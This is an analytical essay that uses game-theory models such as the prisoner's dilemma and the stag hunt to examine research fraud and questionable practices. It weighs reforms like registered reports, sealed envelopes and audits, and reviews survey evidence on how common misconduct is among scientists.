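Zollman's other example is closer to a choice between research projects. Two detectives, Diego and Emilia, are investigating two gangs, and each wants his or her own beliefs to be accurate. Each has an error rate of 19 per cent when investigating the gang from his or her own district and 20 per cent when investigating the other. Diego is 90 per cent sure that the gang from his district is innocent and has no idea about the other, so he would like both of them to investigate the gang from Emilia's district. Emilia is equally sure that the gang from her district is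 innocent and has no idea about the other, so she would like both of them to investigate the gang from Diego's.

Diego's expected penalty is 0.227 if both detectives investigate the familiar gang and 0.235 if both investigate the unfamiliar one. But he and Emilia each do better by choosing the unfamiliar gang, whatever the other does, so they end up with 0.235. The loss is small here, and a large enough difference in expertise removes the dilemma. With error rates of 10 and 40 per cent, for example, each does best to investigate the familiar gang. Zollman finds that some combinations of error rates produce a dilemma even when each detective also cares about the other's accuracy.

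Defecting in these examples means keeping an opinion or picking the wrong suspect, so the examples are not direct evidence about fraud. But they do give reason to doubt that researchers who share a goal will cooperate automatically. Ann and Bob want the same thing, yet their disagreement about the facts is enough to put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Relying on people without trusting them

In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) accepts that scientists usually trust their collaborators but denies that they have to. He defines trusting a colleague as thinking and acting on the assumption that the colleague has good reasons for what he reports. Relying on a colleague means assuming only that he is able to have good reasons and is trying to.

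Machery compares relying on a colleague to picking a baseball player. Ty Cobb has one of the best career batting averages in the sport's history, 0.366, yet he failed nearly two times out of three. His manager couldn't assume that he would get a hit in any given at-bat, but had good reason to put him in the team. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow the directions of a stranger who admits that he isn't sure, and ask again when she meets somebody else. Machery holds that a scientist has good grounds for relying on a colleague if she goes by signs that actually indicate competence and good intentions.

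This view deals well with colleagues who are honest but often wrong. Cheats are harder, because a fabricator isn't trying to have good reasons for his claims. Anyone who relies on him or trusts him falsely assumes that he is. Desmond's credit-seeker, who makes a claim vague because she suspects it won't replicate, isn't trying to have good reasons either.

The baseball comparison also fails here, because everybody in the stadium sees a batter miss, while a fabricated result looks like a hit until somebody repeats the experiment. Machery discusses Rosalind Coleman, a senior scientist who wrote in 2023 that a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory had invented apparently groundbreaking data. His results must have made him look like one of the best people to rely on. After his first exciting findings, she had stopped looking at his original data.

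Asking a second person gives some protection. Suppose the hiker's path forks, she has no idea which way to go, and honest strangers are right 70 per cent of the time. One honest stranger's answer makes her 70 per cent sure, and if a second independently agrees, she can be 84 per cent sure. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the second stranger doesn't care where the path goes and simply repeats what she tells him the first one said, his agreement makes her only 80 per cent sure, or 75 per cent if the chance is one in two. A fabricator who reports what others in his field expect is like this stranger. Researchers can therefore still rely on one another when a minority cheat, but each confirmation is weaker evidence, and those who don't know how many cheats there are will put too much weight on agreement.

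Within a collaboration there is often no one else to ask, so the only protection is to check the partner's work. Machery notes that the collaborators of known fraudsters rarely checked the datasets they were given. He wants scientists to "Rely on, and verify" by routinely questioning their collaborators' data and analyses. Looking through raw data takes far less time than repeating the experiment, and it would probably expose a careless fabricator, though a careful one might escape detection.

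Coleman could have asked to see her postdoc's data at any time, but Monica can hardly demand to inspect her supervisor's. She will often have to decide whether to build her thesis on those data before anyone else has tested them, so she has to judge her supervisor's character.

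## The view that the rules must change

If Monica can't inspect her supervisor's data, her university or a journal could do it for her. Many people who write about the dilemma look to such institutions for a solution. Conscience and the fear of losing colleagues may keep some researchers honest, but on this view the rest will be careful only when universities, funders and journals reward it. Bornmann and Osório, for example, regard much bad behaviour in academia as a rational response to the rules, and conclude that moral appeals alone will not change it.

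In Chakraborty's table, where T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, a researcher gains one point by cheating whether her rival is honest or not. A reform that only lowers T, the payoff for cheating an honest rival, below 3 turns the game into a stag hunt, so honest researchers still have to trust their rivals. A reform that only raises S, the payoff for being honest against a cheat, above 2 makes each researcher's best choice the opposite of her rival's. With S at 2.5, the field would settle at one honest researcher for every two cheats. Honesty is the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if T is below R and S is above P.

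### Sealed envelopes

Erren, Shaw and Morfeld proposed reviving the *pli cacheté*, or sealed envelope, so that researchers could prove they were first without having to publish first. The practice dates from the 1700s. A researcher writes down a finding and deposits it with a learned society, which records the date and opens the envelope later. In May 2000 the French Academy of Sciences opened one that the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin had sent in February 1940, while serving as a soldier. It contained work on an equation named after Andrei Kolmogorov.

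Suppose A and B both deposit envelopes, and B's is earlier. If A has already published the same results in a leading journal, the journal prints a short paper by B and a note that B was first. If B's results went further than A's, the journal publishes B's whole study. Erren and colleagues assume that under this system each researcher's reward no longer depends on when the rival publishes, and that one finished paper is rewarded more than two hurried ones. Under these assumptions, the only equilibrium is for both to publish late.

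In the earlier breakdown of credit for the weak scenario, being first is worth 4 points, a complete paper 1, and a second paper on the CV nothing. Neither researcher knows whose envelope is older, so each expects 2 points for priority, however soon they publish. Publishing late adds the point for completeness. The envelope lowers T from 4 to 2 and raises S from 1 to 3, while R and P stay at 3 and 2. Waiting is now better by one point whatever the rival does.

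In the strong scenario, being first is worth 2 points, a complete paper 1 and a second paper 2. With envelopes, each researcher expects 3 points from publishing early and 2 from waiting, so both still rush. Envelopes end the race for priority, but they don't help where committees count papers.

Researchers might also race to deposit instead of racing to publish. A half-formed idea takes little time to seal, and someone could deposit several guesses and reveal only the right one. Erren and colleagues' game prevents this selective disclosure because somebody opens every envelope. Secrecy can also duplicate work, as when Doeblin's work lay unread for sixty years while other mathematicians worked out much of the same theory themselves.

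The envelope does not prevent fabrication, because its date proves when a researcher wrote down a claim but not that the experiment took place. A fabricator can skip the experiment, get an envelope to the academy before an honest rival, and take the credit for her discovery if his guess is right. Erren and colleagues argue only from the game, so their work does not show how much real researchers would slow down.

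### Raising the price of small offences

Gall and Maniadis (2017), in *Evaluating Solutions for the Problem of False Positives*, asked whether reformers should concentrate on fraud or on questionable research practices. In their basic model, two researchers with equally good results compete for one place in a journal. Each can report honestly, commit minor misconduct by leaving out awkward results, or commit fraud by inventing better ones. The journal takes the more striking paper, so whoever cheats more wins. If both have behaved alike, it chooses at random. Fraud takes more effort than minor misconduct and brings more guilt and a greater risk of punishment.

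Suppose the place is worth 10 points, minor misconduct costs 4 and fraud costs 7. The table shows one researcher's payoffs.

| Her choice | Rival is honest | Rival commits minor misconduct | Rival commits fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor misconduct | 6 | 1 | −4 |
| Fraud | 3 | 3 | −2 |

Without the option of fraud, this would be a prisoner's dilemma with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. When fraud is possible, no choice is best against every rival. Minor misconduct does best against an honest rival, fraud does best against minor misconduct, and honesty does best against fraud because cheating would only lose points. A large group of such researchers settles at 40 per cent honest, 40 per cent committing minor misconduct and 20 per cent committing fraud, where all three choices earn 2 points on average.

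Suppose journals introduce reporting checklists, so that minor misconduct takes 4.5 points from a researcher instead of 4. Fraud falls from 20 to 10 per cent, although it takes as many points as before, and minor misconduct stays at 40 per cent. Researchers who leave out awkward results lose to fraudsters, so when the practice takes more points from them, they will continue it only if they meet fraudsters less often. The shares therefore balance again only when fraud is rarer. If minor misconduct takes more than 5 points, everyone is honest. Minor misconduct is then no longer worthwhile even against an honest rival, and a fraudster would give up 7 points to turn an even chance of the place into a certainty, which is worth only 5.

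Punishing fraud works less well in this model. If the cost of fraud rises from 7 to 8.5, fraud stays at 20 per cent and minor misconduct rises from 40 to 70 per cent. Above 9, fraud disappears but everybody commits minor misconduct. As long as honesty, minor misconduct and fraud all persist, the share of researchers who cheat at all is twice the difference between the costs of fraud and minor misconduct, divided by the value of the place. Funding more replications could raise both costs by the same amount, which would turn some fraud into minor misconduct but leave the total share of cheats unchanged.

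People who can't get away with small offences could commit large ones instead. In the basic model nobody does, because everyone is equally reluctant to commit fraud. Gall and Maniadis also consider the case where some researchers are more reluctant to cheat than others and journals have room for a third of all papers. The table gives the results of their numerical example, along with an honest researcher's chance of getting published, which follows from their formulas.

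| Policy | Honest | Minor misconduct | Fraud | Honest researcher's chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 61% | 29% | 11% | 0% |
| Nobody can commit fraud | 59% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody can commit minor misconduct | 79% | 0% | 21% | 15% |

Stopping minor misconduct cuts total cheating from 39 to 21 per cent, and it is the only policy here that gives honest researchers any chance of a place. But it doubles fraud, because more than a third of the people who would have left out awkward results now invent better ones. The policy reduces total harm only if a case of fraud is less than about 2.7 times as harmful as a case of minor misconduct. Gall and Maniadis count the two as equally harmful, and accept that the analysis would have to change if fraud distorts the evidence much more. Their advice to concentrate on minor misconduct is therefore safer for a field where everyone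 has strong reasons not to commit fraud than for one where some people hardly mind committing it.

According to *The credibility crisis in research*, a compulsory checklist is useful because journals can't always rely on referees to enforce disclosure. If expert referees assumed the worst about every detail an author left out, honest authors would have a reason to disclose everything, but this fails when referees don't know which details the author could have given.

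A journal that adopts a stricter rule alone may only attract authors who would have complied anyway. Suppose two journals each print 20 reproducible papers a year, and one starts to require reproducibility. It may end up with all 40, leaving the field with no more reproducible papers than before. *The credibility crisis in research* suggests that promotion committees and scientific associations should give more credit for papers in strict journals, so that all journals have a reason to tighten their rules together.

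### Making submission costly

Authors usually know a paper's weaknesses better than its reviewers do. In *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021) ask when an author with a weak paper will reveal its weakness by sending it to a modest journal. Suppose a paper is worth 10 points to its author in a top journal and 2 in a modest one. The top journal accepts half of strong papers and a tenth of weak ones, and authors can send rejected papers to the modest journal.

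If submission is free, a weak paper earns 2.8 points on average when its author tries the top journal first and 2 when she doesn't, so authors send every paper there first. If submitting there costs 1 point in fees or time, trying it first with a weak paper earns her only 1.8, so she sends the paper to the modest journal instead. A strong paper is still worth the cost. Any cost between 0.8 and 4 points leads authors to send only their strong papers to the top journal. Economists and biologists call such a cost an honest signal, because only someone with a good paper can expect to earn it back.

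A penalty that falls only on rejected papers also works. If the author loses 1 point to the delay when a paper is rejected, a weak paper sent to the top journal earns 1.9 points on average, just less than 2. If each paper may go to only one journal, no penalty is needed, since a weak paper would then earn 1 point on average from the top journal and a strong one 5.

Tiokhin and colleagues infer that the long waits and fussy formatting rules scientists resent may deter some weak submissions. A journal that abolished them could attract more poor papers and reject more papers of every quality, including good ones by mistake. They acknowledge that the time researchers waste could outweigh this benefit.

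Submission costs reduce the reward for hasty work whether or not rivals are also hasty, so they lower both T and P. But the same fee burdens some researchers more than others. If paying it is equivalent to losing 2 points for a lone scientist but only half a point for a large, well-funded laboratory, the scientist submits only her strong papers and the laboratory submits everything.

The method also fails if reviewers can't tell good papers from bad ones, since both then have the same chance of acceptance. A skilful fabrication may look like the strongest paper submitted, and its author will still pay the fee. Tiokhin and colleagues offer a theoretical model rather than evidence from journals that changed their fees or rules.

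### Accepting papers before the results exist

In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and methods before the researcher collects any data. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided she follows the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Once her plan is accepted, a researcher can't gain an extra publication by *p*-hacking or lose the one she has because of a disappointing result. The format therefore lowers the payoff for *p*-hacking while others stay honest (T) and raises the payoff for staying honest while others *p*-hack (S).

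Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. If researchers reported every test honestly, the share of positive results could not exceed their statistical power, even if all their hypotheses were true. A share of 96 per cent would therefore require at least 96 per cent power, which is far more than psychologists usually have.

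The format was tried earlier in parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claims. According to *Registered reports*, 28.4 per cent of 232 statistical tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4 per cent of 131 tests in registered ones. If telepathy doesn't exist, honest tests at the usual threshold should come out significant about 5 per cent of the time. Only the figure for registered reports is statistically compatible with that.

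Registered reports produce more negative results, apparently without lowering the quality of the studies. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, using 19 criteria. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers. The registered reports supported fewer hypotheses, and their authors were more likely to share materials such as data and code.

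In all these comparisons the researchers themselves chose to use Registered Reports. Careful people and people testing a claim they doubt may be more likely to choose the format, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format didn't change how anyone worked. Courtney Soderberg, who helped lead the study with 353 raters, called its findings preliminary in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*.

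The Center for Open Science announced a randomised trial in *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* that would deal with the problem of self-selection. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review presented to the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, found that the evidence was still limited. The gap between 96 and 44 per cent is so large that self-selection seems unlikely to explain all of it, but nobody yet knows how much it explains.

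Registered reports leave some of the temptation in place. O'Mahony found that papers with more positive findings collected more citations in both registered reports and standard articles, so a researcher with an accepted plan still has a reason to hope for a striking result. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, makes a related objection to preregistration, in which researchers post a plan in advance but usually get no promise of publication. Maziarz argues that because journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and many results depend on small choices of design, a researcher can choose the design most likely to contradict the literature. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". It should be less of a problem in registered reports, because editors can favour a surprising plan but must decide before they know whether the results are surprising.

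Registered reports are also voluntary, so people who want to *p*-hack can submit elsewhere. *PLOS One*, which publishes thousands of papers a year, has published only 62 registered reports since 2020, according to *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale*. Researchers find the format time-consuming, as *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* notes. A postdoc with eighteen months left on her contract may not be able to spend several of them waiting for reviewers to approve a plan.

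A registered report gives researchers less reason to invent a positive result, because the journal would also publish a negative one, but they could still invent data to avoid the work of running the study.

### Changing how evaluators judge researchers

Hiring committees could stop rewarding long publication lists. In a comment on the Leiden Madtrics post, the pharmacologist David Colquhoun suggests asking applicants for their two to four best papers, reading the methods sections closely, and asking technical questions at the interview. He calls this an infallible way to weed out salami slicers and guest authors. It should at least catch guest authors who can't explain the methods. Erren and colleagues also favoured rules that reward quality, and pointed to changes that the German Research Foundation made in 2010 and the US National Institutes of Health made in 2014 to how applicants list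 their publications.

In the strong scenario, this reform takes the 2 points for a second paper off both T and P, but only if every evaluator stops counting papers. Researchers then have no reason to rush or to wait. Sealed envelopes would make partial reform more useful. The date on the envelope would settle priority, so waiting would score higher than rushing once more than half the evaluators stopped counting. A second paper would then be worth less on average than the 1 point for completeness.

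In Higginson and Munafò's model, judging people on a few papers worsened the problem of small, unreliable studies when evaluators also favoured novelty. Colquhoun would have evaluators read the methods, which should expose small samples, but a busy committee may read only the titles and abstracts. A single spectacular fabrication also counts for more among three papers than among sixty.

Some national bodies have moved away from counting publications. The Swiss National Science Foundation has replaced the traditional publication-focused CV with one in which grant applicants describe their achievements in short narratives. France's evaluation agency, Hcéres, relies on peer review and gives more weight to the scope of results than to the number of publications. Chakraborty recommends both approaches and says early results from bodies like the Swiss foundation suggest better recognition of varied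 careers and less gaming of metrics. But he calls the evidence "far from conclusive", partly because nobody has defined "better" precisely, and he wants studies that follow researchers over many years.

Research on incentives is scarce more generally. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* covers 105 studies of reforms, of which only nine concerned rewards and incentives and only five were randomised experiments. The reforms that would change the payoffs most directly are therefore among those with the least evidence.

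### Keeping the metrics and auditing the work

Bornmann and Osório defend metrics on the grounds that society pays researchers to make discoveries but can't easily see how hard they work. A researcher who has found nothing in three years may have been unlucky or idle. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and employers elsewhere often deal with it by paying for results. Bornmann and Osório argue that in science, publications in prestigious journals and the citations that follow take the place of that pay.

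Bornmann and Osório also consider an alternative they call the Insulated Science Model, in which researchers have permanent posts and guaranteed funding. Nobody would need to cheat to keep a job, but Bornmann and Osório fear that some would stop trying. They prefer a middle course based on work by the economist Gustavo Manso, who showed in 2011 that the best way to encourage innovation is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. Tolerating early failure would raise S for a careful young researcher with few papers, since she would keep her job while hastier rivals moved ahead.

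Their claim that metrics maximise scientific output is less convincing because Leibel found that output per researcher has been flat or falling. Researchers may be working harder, but some of that work goes into improving their scores on the metrics.

Bornmann and Osório propose making the rewards harder to win dishonestly. Elite journals would require researchers to submit their raw data, computer code and protocols, and automated systems, including AI, would recalculate the findings before publication. Bornmann and Osório compare this to the live demonstrations at which early scientists had to convince their peers. Such an audit would probably have caught the spreadsheet error in the 2010 paper on government debt, and it would expose anyone who reported an analysis that the data don't support. It couldn't show how many other analyses a researcher had tried first, unless she had written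 her protocol before she had the data.

Invented data would pass the audit, because recalculating the results from a fabricated spreadsheet gives the same answer. The audit therefore mainly makes minor misconduct harder, as Gall and Maniadis recommend, and it could push some people towards fraud, as in their second example. To make fraud harder too, auditors would need to compare the submitted data with the original records. Gall and Maniadis suggest that a neutral organisation could store these records, but they warn that such audits would be expensive and unpopular with scientists, and might demotivate honest ones.

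## Which game researchers are in, and what they believe of each other

Most of these reforms change what a researcher gains or loses by cheating. Casadevall and Fang think scientists often have an easier way out because, unlike Tucker's prisoners, they can talk to each other. They say a scientist who is worried about a rival should contact him. Talking solves only some games, but it would solve the one in their version of the prison story.

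In their story, two friends steal a motorcycle and the police question them separately. Each hears that the charge carries ten years, but that he will get five if he confesses and gives evidence against his friend. If one confesses and the other keeps silent, the silent one gets ten years. The police can't convict anyone without a confession, so both go free if both keep silent, but neither man knows this.

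A man who confesses gets five years whatever his friend does. A man who keeps silent goes free if his friend is silent too, and gets ten years if his friend confesses. Each man therefore does best by matching his friend's choice, which makes this a stag hunt. If a man thinks his friend will keep silent with probability *p*, he will serve 10(1 − *p*) years on average by keeping silent, so he should keep silent if *p* is above a half. In Tucker's story, by contrast, a man should confess even if he is certain his friend will keep silent.

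Suppose the two men could whisper through the wall and knew how weak the evidence was. In Casadevall and Fang's story, each man could believe the other's promise to stay silent. A man who meant to confess would get five years anyway, so he would gain nothing by tricking his friend, and a man who believes his friend's promise does best to keep his own. In Tucker's story, both men would make the same promise, but each would do better by breaking it. A man who planned to confess would be especially keen to promise silence, because he would go free only if his friend believed him.

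### What talking to a rival can change

Casadevall and Fang's first case is the fear that another group will publish a discovery first. They suggest contacting the other group and offering to publish at the same time. Suppose that being first is worth 4 points, and that two groups who publish together get 2 each, plus 1 each because their papers confirm each other. If one group waits as agreed and the other publishes at once, the one that waited gets nothing and the other gets 4. If both rush, either may win, so each expects 2. These payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0) make a prisoner's dilemma, so contacting the other group won't help.

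If confirmation is worth 3 points to each group instead of 1, R rises to 5 and the game becomes a stag hunt. The call is now worth making, and a group should keep its word if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word too.

Casadevall and Fang give some reasons to think that R is high. They argue that scientists tend to cite good work rather than merely early work, and that groups who cooperate gain trust and friendship. But they admit that publishing together could dilute the prestige of a discovery, and they say careers depend too heavily on first-author papers for rival groups to want to merge their findings.

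Their best example comes from astronomy. In 1951, Dutch, American and Australian astronomers each hoped to be first to detect the radio signal that hydrogen gives off between the stars. The Dutch led until a fire damaged their equipment, and the Americans, Ewen and Purcell, found the signal first. They told the other two groups and asked *Nature* to hold their paper until the others could confirm the result. All three reports appeared in the same issue.

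This is an admirable story, but it doesn't show that talking can get rivals out of a dilemma. Ewen and Purcell had already won when they shared the news, and no agreement stopped them from taking the 4 points. Casadevall and Fang attribute their decision to generosity and to the recognition that priority is largely luck, so sole credit was worth less to Ewen and Purcell than the T in the table. Casadevall has published simultaneously with rival groups on three discoveries. He and Fang describe no case in which a rival took advantage of such an offer, so their examples can't show how often such offers work.

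A second case concerns reagents, specialised materials that a laboratory makes for its experiments. Many journals require authors to share these after the paper is published, but not before. A scientist who receives an early request must decide whether to share before the person asking decides whether to use the material to overtake her. He gives up nothing by promising not to. Casadevall and Fang's more useful suggestion is to share the reagent as part of a collaboration with joint credit, because this reduces what he could gain by racing ahead. They cite a survey in which many geneticists said that sharing results had brought them collaborations, publications or funding, while a smaller number had lost credit or commercial opportunities.

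Many scientists present only published work at conferences, for fear that somebody in the audience will use their unpublished results. Everyone would learn more if everyone presented new results. But each scientist does better by holding back, because she learns from other people's new results whether or not she presents her own. A speaker can protect herself by first posting a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read before peer review, though a competitor who sees it may speed up their own work.

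Casadevall and Fang's last case is the choice of journal. Scientists cooperate by sending a paper to the journal that suits it best, and defect by chasing the highest impact factor. They can't telephone their competitors to agree on cooperating, because there are thousands of them. Casadevall and Fang concede that scientists who chase impact factors are acting rationally, and can only advise them to resist. They point out that Hans Krebs published his famous cycle of chemical reactions in *Enzymologia*, a journal few biomedical scientists now know. But he did so decades before anyone used impact factors to choose between job applicants.

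A modeller can turn a publishing decision into almost any of these games by changing one or two payoffs. In *Quantum Game Theory and Open Access Publishing*, Hanauske, Bernius and Dugall model the choice between open-access and traditional publishing first as a game in which one author's gain is the other's loss, then as a prisoner's dilemma, and then as a stag hunt in which an author should choose open access only if her rival is at least two-thirds likely to do so. Kopitar, Plohl and colleagues (2024), in *Two scholarly publishing cultures?*, model the same choice in a population of researchers.

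### What guilt does to the payoffs

Real prisoners cooperate more than the theory predicts. Casadevall and Fang mention a German experiment in which more than half of the inmates who played the prisoner's dilemma cooperated. They suggest this is because criminals despise informers. A prisoner who would be ashamed to inform, or who fears retaliation from other prisoners, gains less by confessing than the shorter sentence alone would give him.

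Researchers may also feel guilty about cheating. Suppose the two groups who could publish together face the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and a researcher who cheats loses 1.5 points to guilt.

| Her choice | Rival is honest | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 3 | 0 |
| Cheating, without guilt | 4 | 2 |
| Cheating, with guilt | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who feels no guilt does best to cheat whatever her rival does, but one who feels guilt does best to match her rival, so she is in a stag hunt. If a share *p* of her rivals are honest, her average payoff is 3*p* from honesty and 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 0.5, from cheating. Honesty is therefore at least as good as cheating if at least half of her rivals are honest.

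The more guilt a researcher feels about cheating, the fewer honest rivals she needs for honesty to be her best choice. If guilt lowers her payoff from cheating by *g* points, and *g* is between 1 and 2, she does best to be honest when the share of honest rivals is at least 2 − *g*. That share is 80 per cent at 1.2 points and 20 per cent at 1.8 points. Below 1 point she always cheats, and above 2 she never does.

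Her beliefs matter here because she loses more by staying honest against a cheat (P − S = 2) than she gains by cheating an honest rival (T − R = 1). In Chakraborty's table S is 1, so both differences are 1. With the same 1.5 points of guilt, cheating then earns her 2.5 against an honest rival, where honesty earns 3, and 0.5 against a cheat, where honesty earns 1. Honesty is now dominant, so her choice no longer depends on what she believes about others.

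So guilt can make one researcher always honest and another a conditional cooperator, who stays honest as long as enough others do. Which one they become may depend on what happens to honest people in their fields. Guilt may be enough if honest researchers only progress more slowly than cheats, but if honest researchers lose their jobs, it may work only for those who think most of their rivals are honest.

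The guilt could also depend on what other researchers do. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* suggests scientists often go along with whatever is usual in their discipline, either because everybody does it or because they assume it is the right way to work. Suppose her guilt is 1.5*p* points, where *p* is the share of her rivals she thinks are honest. Then even in Chakraborty's table, cheating gains her 1 − 1.5*p*, and she stays honest only if she thinks at least two-thirds of her rivals are honest.

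A conditional cooperator who underestimates her rivals' honesty may cheat when honesty would earn her more. Suppose 70 per cent of her rivals are honest but she believes that only 40 per cent are. By the table above, she expects 1.2 points from honesty and 1.3 from cheating, so she cheats. Her cheating harms her field and earns her 1.9 points, when honesty would have earned her 2.1.

### What researchers admit, and what they think of others

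Researchers tend to think badly of their colleagues. For *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Melissa Anderson and two colleagues surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Most endorsed ideals like Merton's norms, but on average they thought other scientists broke these norms more than they kept them. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* lists the behaviour they had in mind as secrecy, judging claims by who makes them, self-interest and dogmatism. A scientist could be guilty of all four without publishing a false result, so the survey is better evidence of mistrust than of cheating.

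Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, found that about 2 per cent of scientists, pooled from seven surveys, admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. In twelve surveys that asked about colleagues, about 14 per cent knew of somebody who had. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites three meta-analyses, the latest from 2021, in which 2 to 3 per cent admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and 14 to 30 per cent had observed it in colleagues.

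These figures are compatible with everyone telling the truth, and they don't show that scientists think others are seven times as dishonest as themselves. If 2 per cent of scientists have altered data and each knows the work of eight colleagues well enough to notice, the chance that at least one of the eight has done it is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. Several people may also report the same case. One survey in Fanelli's review avoided this double counting by asking only one researcher per department about that department, and just 5.2 per cent had observed fabrication or falsification.

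Fanelli thinks 2 per cent is too low, because people who have falsified data have good reason to deny it. Among postdoctoral researchers in San Francisco, 3.4 per cent said they had modified data, while 17 per cent said they were willing to select or omit data to improve their results. The wording of the question also matters. When Fanelli counted only questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the share who admitted it fell to about 1 per cent.

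Other researchers have asked people to guess how many of their colleagues cheat, which is closer to the belief that matters in the guilt example. Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017), in *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists*, repeated a survey that more than 2,000 American psychologists had answered about falsifying data and nine less serious practices, such as reporting only the studies that worked. For the average practice, 30 per cent of the Americans admitted that they had used it at least once, and they guessed that 39 per cent of psychologists had. Among the Italians, 27 per cent admitted it and the guess was 48 per cent.

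To get more truthful answers, the American researchers told some participants that the size of a donation to charity depended on how honest they were. Admissions of the nine practices other than falsifying data rose only a little on average, from 33 to 37 per cent. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agnoli and colleagues' sample was much smaller than the American one. Of the 1,167 people they invited, 277 answered at least part of the questionnaire. On average, the Italians guessed that 18.7 per cent of their colleagues had falsified data, while 2.3 per cent, or five people, admitted to doing so themselves. They also thought that only about a quarter of those who had used a practice would admit it. If that were right, more than 80 per cent would have used the average practice. But Agnoli and colleagues doubt such estimates,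 since researchers can't know in detail how their colleagues work or what they would say in a survey.

For *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (2024), Schneider, Allum and colleagues surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Austria, Croatia, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2018. Each respondent rated how common nine practices from a list of 25 were, first in recent papers in their field and then in their own, on a scale from "in no recent publications" to "in all recent publications".

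More than nine in ten respondents admitted to at least one of the 25 practices. But to estimate how common each practice was, Schneider and colleagues multiplied the share of people who used it by how often they used it. About half of the Danish respondents had listed somebody who didn't deserve authorship on a recent paper, and this affected about one in five of the respondents' recent papers. On average, respondents thought a practice was 3.9 times as common in their field's papers as in their own.

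Only 22 per cent of the Danish researchers and 4 per cent of the others completed the survey, and careful people may have been more likely to take part. Respondents who did not know what their colleagues did may also have chosen the middle of the scale, which counts as half of all papers, far more than almost anyone admitted to.

The strongest evidence that fewer people admit to fraud than commit it comes from the Netherlands. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, used a method called randomised response. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin, then answers truthfully on heads and says yes regardless on tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin or from a truthful answer. But if 54 per cent say yes, 50 points come from the coin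 and the other 4 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 8 per cent of people have committed fraud.

From 6,813 responses, Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated that 4.3 per cent of respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years, 4.2 per cent had falsified data or results, and 8.3 per cent had done at least one of these. The last figure is about four times Fanelli's, over a shorter period. The method probably makes people more candid, but it also magnifies the effect of mistakes. If one honest person in fifty misread the instructions in the coin version and answered yes, the estimate would rise by about 2 percentage points. The survey's response rate was 21 per cent at the universities where the researchers could calculate it.

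The Dutch researchers also rated their own commitment to scientific norms at 6.1 on a seven-point scale and their peers' adherence to them at 4.2. This comparison is partly unfair because the researchers rated their own beliefs but their peers' behavior.

### Whether researchers think too badly of each other

Researchers probably judge their colleagues' everyday research practices too harshly compared with their own. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, surveyed 11,050 researchers in Sweden, who on average rated themselves as better than others in their field at following good research practice. They also rated their own field as better than other fields. If the respondents were typical of Swedish researchers, their average ratings of themselves and of their colleagues should have matched. The respondents may really have been better than those who didn't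 answer, but the same pattern appeared in every academic field.

The Danish survey suggests the same. Respondents thought the six most common practices, which include citing irrelevant work to please someone, were two to three times as common in their field's papers as in their own. These beliefs could be accurate only if respondents hid between half and two-thirds of their own cases, even though the survey was anonymous. That seems unlikely for padding a reference list, which most of them admitted to. For stealing unpublished ideas, the ratio was nine or ten to one. People have much more reason to lie about that, so the gap may reflect dishonest answers as well as exaggerated suspicion.

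Researchers also seem to underestimate good behaviour. In *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, the share of respondents who said they had ever posted data or code online was higher than respondents guessed for their colleagues. Hardly anyone has a reason to hide this, so secrecy can't explain the gap. But supporters of open data may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would inflate the reported share.

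Some of the evidence that researchers are too suspicious of each other is weaker than it looks. According to *Leaving academia*, 74 per cent of PhD candidates thought that at least one questionable practice occurred in their discipline, and 63 per cent thought so of their own workplace. This gap may not reflect excessive suspicion, because a discipline contains many more people than a workplace and so is more likely to include somebody who cuts corners. Editors might be expected to know best how common misconduct is, because they see papers from many authors. In *Transparency in conducting and reporting research*, editors thought fabrication, falsification and plagiarism were more common than authors did, which is a reason not to dismiss authors' suspicions as paranoia.

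It is hard to say whether researchers overestimate fraud. The Italian psychologists' guess of 18.7 per cent is eight times the rate they admitted, but only about twice the Dutch estimate for all fields. The Italians were guessing about whole careers and the Dutch were answering about three years, so the gap could be smaller if both had covered the same period.

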